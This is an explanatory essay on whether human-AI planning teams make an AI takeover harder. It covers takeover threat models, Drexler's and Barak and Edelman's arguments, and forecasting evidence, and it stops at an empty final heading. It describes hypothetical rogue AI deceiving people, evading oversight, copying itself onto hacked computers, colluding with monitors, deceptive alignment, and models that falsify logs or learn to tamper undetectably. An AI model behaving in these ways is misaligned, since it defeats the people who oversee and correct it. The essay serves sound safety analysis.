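# Do human-AI planning teams make an AI takeover harder?

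## What would it mean to raise the bar for an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote in the early decades of computing. People now plan with the help of AI, so a system attempting a takeover would probably face defenders who had AI of their own, unlike the unaided people in many accounts. Whether it would then have to be much more capable to win depends on what "more capable" means and on what kind of evidence could show it.

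### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. This can happen because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade human judges more often without being right more often. Misalignment can also happen because a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

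Neither failure requires a machine to want anything as a person does. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was attempting to reach that goal. A rogue AI is one that pursues goals, in this sense, that its developers and users did not intend, and that resists correction. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but not rogue, since nothing it did would have stopped its makers from retraining it.

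Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control", which overlaps with takeover only in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including some that might last only a few hours. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to clarify the definitions by placing twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A takeover lies at the persistent end. It need not reach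 their worst category, "strict" loss of control, which they reserve for events such as human extinction, because people could survive a takeover but have no further say.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts gradual change, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Such change may be bad for other reasons, but if people accept every step, it is not a takeover, because it does not happen against their will.

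Planning matters in an AI takeover because a takeover would be a long project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the abilities a rogue AI would probably need, including carrying out plans despite obstacles, deceiving people, evading oversight and making copies of itself. The system would have to use several of these in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. Experts disagree on how much of each would be enough.

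That report, published in February 2026, judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough. The gap has narrowed since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the time horizon of public models for the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. On METR's original plot, the horizon had doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A takeover would presumably take longer than any task in such a test, and the people opposing it would be responding to it.

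### The defenders

Planning matters to those people too, as an exercise by the American research institute RAND suggests. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, in which participants played senior officials of the US National Security Council advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They first struggled to work out who had attacked. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether the culprit was China, a terrorist group or a rogue AI, so a wrong guess would have been harmful. Many participants thought existing capabilities would not be enough. They asked for rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

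Besides governments, the defenders include armed forces, AI companies and the operators of power grids, financial networks and cloud platforms. AI companies can monitor their own models, restrict what the models may do and, while they still have control, switch them off. The operators run the systems that an attacker would most want to reach. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses the hope that such infrastructure could become secure enough to stop even a superintelligence in the act, without anyone having to confine it beforehand. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the release of specialised "tool AI" to counter it.

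The defending groups do not answer to one commander or use the same tools. An AI company might plan with its newest model while a water utility has an old one or none. Any statement about "the defenders' AI" is therefore an average over groups with very unequal AI, and an attacker can choose to attack the weakest.

### The bar, and three ways to raise it

The bar is the minimum capability a rogue AI would need for a given chance of taking over, against the defenders as they are and from a fixed starting position. The definition specifies a chance because no sharp line separates systems that could take over from systems that could not, and a one-in-a-hundred chance requires less capability than even odds. It fixes the starting position because the same model would need less skill to do harm with wide permissions on a cloud platform than without an internet connection.

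*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for a similar threshold, the point at which AI agents can outdo the most capable human groups at real-world strategy. One commenter found this odd because the threshold rises if people gain strong help from AI, so AI might never meet it, however powerful it became. The bar defined above is meant to move in this way, because it depends on what the defenders have.

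The bar for an AI takeover can rise in three senses, which an invented scale of capability helps to separate. Suppose a rogue AI needs 50 points to have an even chance against unaided people. The defenders then adopt AI systems of 45 points, and the rogue AI now needs 60 for the same chance. The bar has risen by 10 points in absolute capability. The margin, which is the lead the rogue AI needs over the defenders' own AI, is 15 points.

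The absolute bar and the margin can move in opposite directions. Suppose that some years later the defenders' AI has reached 80 points and the bar stands at 85. The absolute bar has risen by another 25 points, but the margin has shrunk from 15 to 5, so a rogue AI only slightly ahead of the defenders' tools would now have an even chance. The margin matters a great deal if a rogue AI comes from the same few companies as the defenders' tools, at about the same time, because it would start with hardly any lead. The margin also matters if defenders are slow to adopt new models, because the delay gives a rogue AI a lead without it being any more capable.

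Finally, raising the bar could mean delaying when any system reaches it. The length of the delay depends on the pace of AI progress as much as on how far the bar rises. A 10-point rise would take the best systems two years to make up if they gain 5 points a year, but only two months if they gain 5 points a month. To take a less artificial measure, if time horizons double every four months, a bar that required twice the time horizon would delay the danger by four months, and one that required ten times the horizon would delay it by about thirteen months. The delay would be shorter if the defenders' search for better tools sped up AI progress, which it may well do, since a general model that plans better for defenders could also plan better if it went rogue.

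No real scale has the tidy units of the invented one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every current measure of AI can roughly rank systems, but that none shows how much better one is than another in general. This is true of time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold gain in time horizon is therefore not a fixed gain in capability, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

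Games have a better measure of skill, the Elo rating, which is familiar from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score when they meet. But a rating measures success against opponents in one particular game, so a lead of 200 points in chess has no direct equivalent in running a company or defending a power grid.

### Narrow AI and planning teams

Narrow AI is AI used for bounded tasks whose results people can check. The term describes how a system is used, so it can apply even to a general-purpose system. A traditional chess engine can only play chess, but the strongest tools of 2026 are general-purpose models, which *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, from Security Management, describes as able to perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. If a grid operator asks such a model which substations a city most needs to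 keep running, and then tests the answer in a simulator, the operator is using a general model as narrow AI.

Barak and Edelman make nearly the same distinction in different words. They call a goal short-term if its product can be judged on its own merits, like a bridge design that must carry a given amount of traffic at the lowest cost. A strategy for raising a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. Some of their short-term systems act in the world, by driving cars or trading shares, so narrow AI need not be passive.

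AI is also strongest at work that can be checked. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success and works best when a computer can test the answer. Models have improved more slowly at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of strategy looks more like these tasks than like coding.

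Giving a model a bounded task does not make the model safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Barak and Edelman concede that training on short tasks might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, though they expect this to be an easier problem than aligning a system built to pursue such goals. Limiting a model to narrow tasks protects people only to the extent that they can check its results.

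In a human-AI planning team, people choose among plans that AI systems help them generate, test and revise. They might set the aim, have one model draft several plans and another look for ways to defeat them, send the remaining plans back for revision, and then decide. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, describes a similar division of labour in armed forces, where people keep the higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the laws of war, and leave much of the technical and tactical detail to the system.

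### Two comparisons

Nobody can run a takeover to see how a human-AI planning team would fare, so the evidence has to come from other tasks. Comparing the team with unaided people shows whether AI help raises the bar at all, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether its human members contribute to the rise. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a team that beats people alone and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the people alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call this synergy complementarity.

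A human-AI team can do better than humans alone but still do worse than the AI alone. In a hypothetical example, officials face 100 simulated attacks on a power grid, and a plan succeeds if the hospitals keep their electricity. Officials without AI succeed 40 times, and an AI working alone succeeds 70 times. Officials who review the AI's plans, and may replace them, succeed 60 times, because they fix 5 plans that would have failed but spoil 15 that would have worked. If they had fixed 15 and spoiled 5, the team would have succeeded 80 times, more than either the officials or the AI alone.

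In real experiments, human-AI teams have sometimes beaten both the people and the AI working alone, and sometimes done worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. The researchers think this is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The fake-review result is closer to the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found in a much larger set of studies that teams generally did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI. The finding that teams did worse than the better of the two rests on far less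 evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI alone.

There can be good reason to keep people on a planning team even if the AI would do better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that comparing the team with unaided people is still useful where safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. Defence against a rogue AI is such a case. Officials who handed over all 100 decisions to gain those 10 extra successes would be trusting a system that might be misaligned, and they could not tell from a simulation score whether it was. A rogue AI would also change in response to the people studying it, which hotel reviews and bird pictures do not.

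## Why might people with narrow AI be harder to defeat?

The argument that narrow AI would make people harder to defeat rests on four premises, though some versions don't need all of them. The first is that the outcome of a conflict depends on the two sides' relative capabilities. The second is that people can get most of the benefit of AI from systems that do limited tasks whose results can be checked. The third is that a rogue AI gains no decisive advantage from making long plans of its own. The fourth is that the defenders have their AI in time to use it. The researcher Eric Drexler developed the most ambitious version of the argument in 2019, before chatbots came into general use.

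### Superpowers and supercapabilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists six tasks at which a superintelligent AI might excel: improving AI itself, economic production, technology research, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. He calls a large enough advantage in one of them a "superpower". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that this definition is demanding, because an agent has a superpower only if its abilities at the task "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time.

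Drexler uses the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, as distinct from a superpower, which depends on the margin over rivals. A system that finds flaws in software a thousand times faster than any human team has a supercapability. It has no superpower if the companies that write the software own a similar system and repair the flaws just as fast. Drexler thinks that superintelligence would certainly bring supercapabilities, but that superpowers would also require a lopsided situation that may never arise.

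Drexler accepts that a superpower could arise if a developer used AI to speed up its own AI research and left its nearest competitor far behind. It is also doubtful that a takeover requires a superpower. Bostrom's definition compares one agent with everyone else combined, but defenders do not automatically join forces, and an attacker need only be stronger than those it attacks.

### A prepared world

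Drexler imagines a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, instead of a single superintelligent agent. One job could be developing new services. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle puns in several languages at once but would still only translate. Drexler claims that services could come first, and that a world that had used them to prepare could live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share its values. He does not expect services to keep dangerous agents from ever appearing.

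The preparation would begin with a design competition between AI systems, in which a red team invents attacks and a blue team invents defences. The simulations could assume that an attack is technically possible whenever this is in doubt, and give the defenders far greater resources. Designers would need a working idea of nearly everything that anyone could physically build, because the defences would not cover an attack that the red team had missed.

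People would then deploy the winning defences before any threat appeared, with more computing power and equipment than seemed necessary. Surveillance would track physical capabilities so that the security services could put a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do. The last step would be to use ample resources for physical security, stopping threats before they matured. Crude measures might harshly restrict what people may own, but Drexler hopes that well-designed ones could be milder.

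This scheme doesn't require aligning a general AI agent, but it does require time to prepare without opposition, and a rogue AI that already existed might well oppose it. Powerful governments would also have to accept worldwide surveillance by a service they all consider impartial. Drexler sets most of the politics aside and presents the scheme only as an abstract sketch.

Parts of the scheme would be useful without the rest. Drexler mentions operating systems that already come with mathematically proved security guarantees, which he calls unhackable. That goes too far, since a proof covers only the software and the assumptions behind it, and doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. But unlike most other defences, a proof does not weaken when the attacker becomes more intelligent.

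Alexander doubted that services could do every task. Planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for instance, requires common sense drawn from knowledge of many fields, because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler's answer is that a system could have such broad knowledge and provide a service without being an agent. Alexander also wondered whether developers could separate thinking from agency, since even studying a problem involves deciding what to read next. And if agents were more effective than services, there would be pressure to build them.

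Events have supported Alexander's view on this point. Companies now sell AI agents widely, and the same general model can translate, write software and comment on strategy. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models make general agents easier to build than he had expected. The services picture survives mainly as a way to use a general model, by giving it one bounded job at a time. That is narrow AI in the sense used here, but the defenders still rely on models that could also act as agents.

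### Short-term AI against long-term AI

Barak and Edelman (2022) ask for much less preparation. They object to the usual picture of a battle between AI and humans because people would fight with every tool they had, including AI. They think the contest that matters is between people with short-term AI, whose products can be judged on their own merits, and AI that pursues long-term goals, perhaps with short-term AI of its own.

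They argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first, which they grant for the sake of argument, is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, where "powerful" means far better than all of today's people in many fields. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that used only short-term AI would fall badly behind its rivals. If the second hypothesis is false, people could do without long-term AI and lose little, and a rogue AI would have to be stronger than a future humanity equipped with excellent tools to take control.

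The claim that people could lose control only if the second hypothesis were true is doubtful. If it is false, and short-term AI can be just as powerful, then good tools for the defenders are possible. But people could still lose if the defenders have not acquired those tools, or if people cannot act on the results as fast as a machine can. Barak and Edelman are better understood as describing an opportunity for the defenders than a guarantee.

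In a thought experiment, Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some, and people decide. The adviser must be able to explain each suggestion by its effect on something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, an AI chief executive picks the best long-term strategy, which may have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program sacrificing its queen, when the only justification may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company would gain nothing unless it followed the strategy to the end, so its directors would have to trust the AI blindly.

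Barak and Edelman expect the adviser to be useful but see little evidence that the chief executive would be, largely because they think greater intelligence brings diminishing returns over long time horizons. They cannot rule out an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling" for good decisions, but they find no support for the idea in AI's successes so far.

If the thought experiment is applied to a takeover, the defenders can use only plans that their members understand well enough to approve. A rogue AI doesn't need anyone's approval, so it can follow a plan that nobody could explain. The size of the defenders' disadvantage depends on how often the best plan is also hard to understand. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of scientists to discover. This suggests that defenders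 could check a security patch or an evacuation timetable, but it may be impossible to check in advance whether a strategy for a conflict lasting years would work.

Being answerable to people may also make a human-AI team easier to trust. When *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked what would stop a human with an AI adviser from turning into an AI with a human attached. Another replied that even if the two were equally competent, the human with an adviser would probably win, because others would find that combination less dangerous and be more willing to trust it. Since a takeover would probably require the cooperation of many people, trust could matter a great deal. The advantage disappears if the rogue AI conceals what it is or works through a human front.

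Barak and Edelman also suggest that people could extract short-term modules from a long-term system, keeping most of its usefulness with less of the risk. They cite AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Some of its components inspired improvements in Stockfish, a conventional engine that later surpassed programs of AlphaZero's type. But Stockfish drew on ideas from AlphaZero rather than using a working part removed from it. A critic of the essay thought it unclear how anyone would extract such a part even in principle.

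### Reinforcement learning and agents that work for days

There was a technical reason to expect that developers would train powerful AI on short tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system that acts over many steps may get a reward only at the end. If each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward after *H* steps is (1 − *p*)^*H*, which shrinks exponentially as *H* grows. When *p* is 5%, about 36% of attempts get through 20 steps but only 0.6% get through 100, so on long tasks the system hardly ever gets a signal to learn from. A system acting in the world also can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can.

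When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it routinely, and agents can work on a project for days. The same formula suggests how this became possible. A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text should run into fewer dead ends, and if the chance *p* of a dead end at each step is 0.5%, 61% of attempts get through 100 steps. Developers can also reset software and try again, as they can with a game. Barak and Edelman were therefore too pessimistic about long tasks on a computer. But success at coding does not remove the difficulty of a takeover, which would offer few intermediate rewards and no second attempt.

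Barak and Edelman reserve the term "long-term AI" for systems that pursue goals on the scale of taking over the world, which might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. An agent doesn't qualify just because it works for a long time. If it spends three days writing a program that a set of tests can check in a minute, the program is still a short-term product.

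Narrow AI has nevertheless become harder to distinguish from AI that can carry out long plans. One reader of the essay objected that good science and engineering already depend on long plans. Hamilton's outline of a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was not obviously useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. An AI agent on a three-day project also has to set intermediate goals and work around obstacles, and it would use the same skills in a much longer plan.

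Some evidence suggests that the distinction still matches a real difference in what AI does well. AI still does best at checkable work, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the gap between its performance on this and on open-ended work is growing. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But this helps planning teams only indirectly. If AI remains poor at open-ended strategy, a rogue AI will be poor at it too, and a takeover will be hard even against people who have no AI.

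### Could short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on a short-term objective will not reliably develop a long-term goal unless the two are connected. They illustrate this with GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. After about ten repetitions of "blah", another "blah" is a very safe prediction. A model that maximised its total score over a long text it wrote itself might therefore make a few bad predictions to start the repetition, then repeat the word for ever. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text written by people.

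A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing* described two ways in which a long-term goal could arise anyway. The first begins with an ordinary business that wants good code from an AI. Running the code and looking at the results works better than judging the code and the AI's explanation on paper, so competition favours running it. But this also rewards code that falsifies logs or hides users' complaints. When the business discovers the tampering months later and trains the model against it, the model may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires it to plan further ahead than anyone intended. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind with roughly the methods then in use.

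Edelman replied that this could happen only if businesses ignored the danger, and that even a superhuman AI would struggle to hide all its tampering. Some of the damage would come to light, and much of it would hurt the company using the AI, giving it a reason to act. Another participant was less hopeful, expecting companies to use a quick fix for each visible failure without asking whether the underlying problem remained, much as doctors overuse antibiotics.

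The other route is deceptive alignment. Suppose a system acquires an arbitrary long-term goal during training. If it behaves exactly as its trainers wish, training does not push it to change the goal, so a system with almost any goal could score well. The commenter estimated a chance of about 25% that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes. Edelman found it plausible but speculative, and pointed out that it would have to happen "extremely consistently" to make the second hypothesis true, since even a few powerful systems without long-term goals would show that such systems are possible.

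That is a correct defence of the essay's logic, but it is less helpful to someone choosing an adviser. If one model in twenty were deceptive and tests could not identify it, the defenders would not know which advisers to trust, even though most would be sound. The commenter made much the same point and added that if the honest models were also less useful, developers might unknowingly select the deceptive ones.

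Barak's remedy was to divide the work among several AIs. In a company, one AI would propose a feature and state which simple measure it should improve, another would write the code, and a third would look for faults in it. Each would have its own objective, and people would understand the measures even if they could not follow the code. The critic liked the idea but compared the managers to laypeople overseeing senior engineers who cared only about looking good that day. In the critic's experience, people in that position get good results by building trust in experts over many years, and cannot reliably settle an argument between two of them. Officials watching two AI systems argue about how to defend a power grid would have the same difficulty.

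Vanessa Kosoy, another critic, doubted that people could state the right tasks. In a cyberwar between a long-term AI and people with short-term AI, every step might be a short-term problem, but someone would still have to define what counts as preventing a hack. Barak answered that hacking is unusually well specified, because experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities and can verify that an attack works. This answer applies better to attack than to defense, because a working attack proves that a flaw exists, but only a full mathematical proof could show that a network has no flaws left.

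A further objection is that, even if the argument about long-range planning is right, a rogue AI with no advantage in elaborate strategy would avoid it. The AI would instead use a short, simple plan that relied on its engineering skill, such as breaking into as many computers as possible and hiding copies of itself there. In reply, one of the authors asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than ambitious people with short-term AI, who could try the same thing. Deterrence and coordination might work against both, so long as the rogue AI was not significantly more capable than the people opposing it. That condition is a large concession, because the dispute is about whether a rogue AI would have such a lead.

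### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view without imagining a contest between two kinds of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean predictable either.

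In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have long gained by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They accept that machines far outdo people where speed is decisive, as in chess, but they think people already perform close to the limit in many other fields, where most of the remaining error is unavoidable because events are partly random. They therefore predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would be valuable in a takeover.

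It is hard to tell from human performance alone where such limits lie. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. People had stalled at about 40% accuracy, which looked like a natural limit until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Researchers have tested part of the prediction by studying persuasion. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found that leading models were more persuasive than champion debaters and expert political canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the result does not carry over to ordinary life, where a persuader must first get people to listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a similar view but warns that researchers understand AI's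 persuasive abilities much less well than its skill at hacking or mathematics.

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about persuasion, arguing that intelligence is of limited help in getting a dog to give up a bone. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a person is much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something nicer. The 2026 study supports the commenter, at least for written conversation. It doesn't settle whether a machine could talk an engineer into handing over a power station, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about.

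*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection: people with AI come out ahead of AI by definition, because comparing AI with "human plus AI" counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the human. This is a fair criticism of the claim about intelligence, but the comparison is meaningful in a conflict because the defenders would have AI. They would match a rogue AI only if their AI was about as good and they did not overrule it at the wrong times, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

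Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to the possibility of a sudden break. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, interrupts the trend. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling AI transformative and expected highly capable models to remain widely available. They treat alignment as one of many defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

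That last belief is more reassuring about jobs than about takeover, because the defenders are organisations too. A hospital that needs three years to approve a security tool will defend itself with a three-year-old tool, while a rogue AI needs no such approval. Slow adoption does help in one way, since a hospital that uses little AI gives a rogue model fewer systems to act through.

### Does the defenders' AI have to come first?

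Drexler's plan depends on defensive AI coming first, because all the testing and building takes place before the hostile agent appears. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the two sides having roughly equal AI. Even that condition may not hold if the rogue AI is a company's newest model. For example, a company might finish training a model in January and release it in June, and a water utility might adopt it the following January. If the model goes rogue as soon as it is trained, it has a lead of five months over most defenders and a year over the utility. The company's only AI of equal strength would be copies of the rogue model, which would make poor guards.

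Drexler proposes using varied AI systems to address this kind of problem. The world's AI systems together should be more capable than any single one, and developers can train the same design many times, on different data and for different purposes, and have the resulting systems check one another. This works only if the systems do not collude and someone has trained them before they are needed.

Some work keeps its value even when the attacker's AI is stronger. If a model finds a flaw in the utility's software this year and an engineer repairs it, a far more capable model cannot exploit that flaw two years later. A rehearsed plan for running the pumps by hand also stays useful. Advice given during an attack is less reliable, because a more capable attacker may already have anticipated it. Defensive AI can therefore make a takeover harder without ever being the strongest AI, if people use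 it early enough. The critic who proposed the two routes to long-term goals agreed that a deliberate focus on narrow systems could postpone the danger considerably, though not indefinitely. A stronger model will still find some flaws that the weaker one missed.

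## Does greater intelligence keep paying off in long-range planning?

A more capable model finds more flaws in software, but Barak and Edelman doubt that it would also plan much better over years. They claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. The error of any forecast grows until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be an average year. A sophisticated forecaster can beat the rule by a wide margin before that point, but extra intelligence doesn't help afterward because no method does better than the rule.

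Their main example is the weather. Technology has made forecasts much better, but accuracy still drops sharply as forecasters look further ahead, and even the most elaborate models are useful only over days to weeks. They also cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. He advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that no statistical method can, and to work on the ones in between.

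If the claim holds for politics and war, a rogue AI far more intelligent than its opponents would gain little by planning further ahead than they do. It would have to rely on other skills, such as hacking.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The mathematics of chaos gives the claim a precise form. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial measurement is wrong by δ, the error after a time *t* is roughly δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The time this takes is the forecast horizon, *T*:

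*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm (ln), large gains in precision extend the forecast only slightly. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand, so making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

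Barak and Edelman claim only that small initial differences in companies or countries can matter a great deal later, not that these systems meet the formal definition of chaos. Outside physics, the formula is therefore an analogy. It also applies to the exact state of a system, and other features can be predictable for much longer. For example, we can safely predict that July in Stockholm will be warmer than January, though nobody can forecast the temperature at noon on a particular day next July. A takeover plan could rely on similar regularities, such as companies continuing to connect important machines to the internet, without predicting who wins an election.

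The value of 20 extra days also depends on how long the contest lasts. They would matter little in a decades-long struggle, but they could decide a cyberattack that is over in a week.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists. The presence of chaos doesn't prove that, but the AI would also have to identify which of its many candidate strategies would work, and for a plan lasting years this requires a long-range forecast.

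### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman look for the same pattern in human careers. They reproduce figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from Swedish men's army entrance tests, which are scored on a scale with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
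| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The politicians and chief executives, who make the longest-term decisions, scored lower than the doctors and lawyers but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

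The way people get these jobs weakens that inference. Medical schools select largely on academic results, so doctors would score well on tests even if their work needed less intelligence. Voters and company boards look for experience, contacts, ambition and social skills as well as intelligence, and few candidates are exceptional in all of these.

Modest intelligence scores among leaders are compatible with no diminishing returns to intelligence. Suppose that fitness to run a large company is the sum of nine independent traits that count equally, one of which is intelligence. Each extra unit of intelligence then helps as much as the one before. Yet people three standard deviations above the mean in overall fitness would average only one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, which is close to the 0.85 in the table.

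Barak and Edelman anticipate part of this objection. They say chief executives are paid so much that companies would probably have hired more intelligent ones if that helped. But boards can do this only if they can tell who will perform well, and Barak and Edelman also say that success and failure at the top are hard to distinguish even in hindsight. Chief executives of larger companies also have higher scores, which might mean that intelligence is more useful in bigger jobs, or only that it helps people get them. No one in the table is far outside the normal human range, so the figures are a poor guide to what a much more intelligent machine could do.

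### ForecastBench

Forecasting contests test the claim more directly than careers do, because they score predictions. They also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast political events much better than trained people do.

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible with the same information, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. Good forecasters' scores are therefore close together, and it takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another.

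ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with recorded predictions from superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistical series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events.

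In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

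The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the other companies' systems were about 0.15. The institute says these results fit parity better than a lead for AI. They do not prove parity, since a modest real difference could also produce them.

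### The dispute over parity

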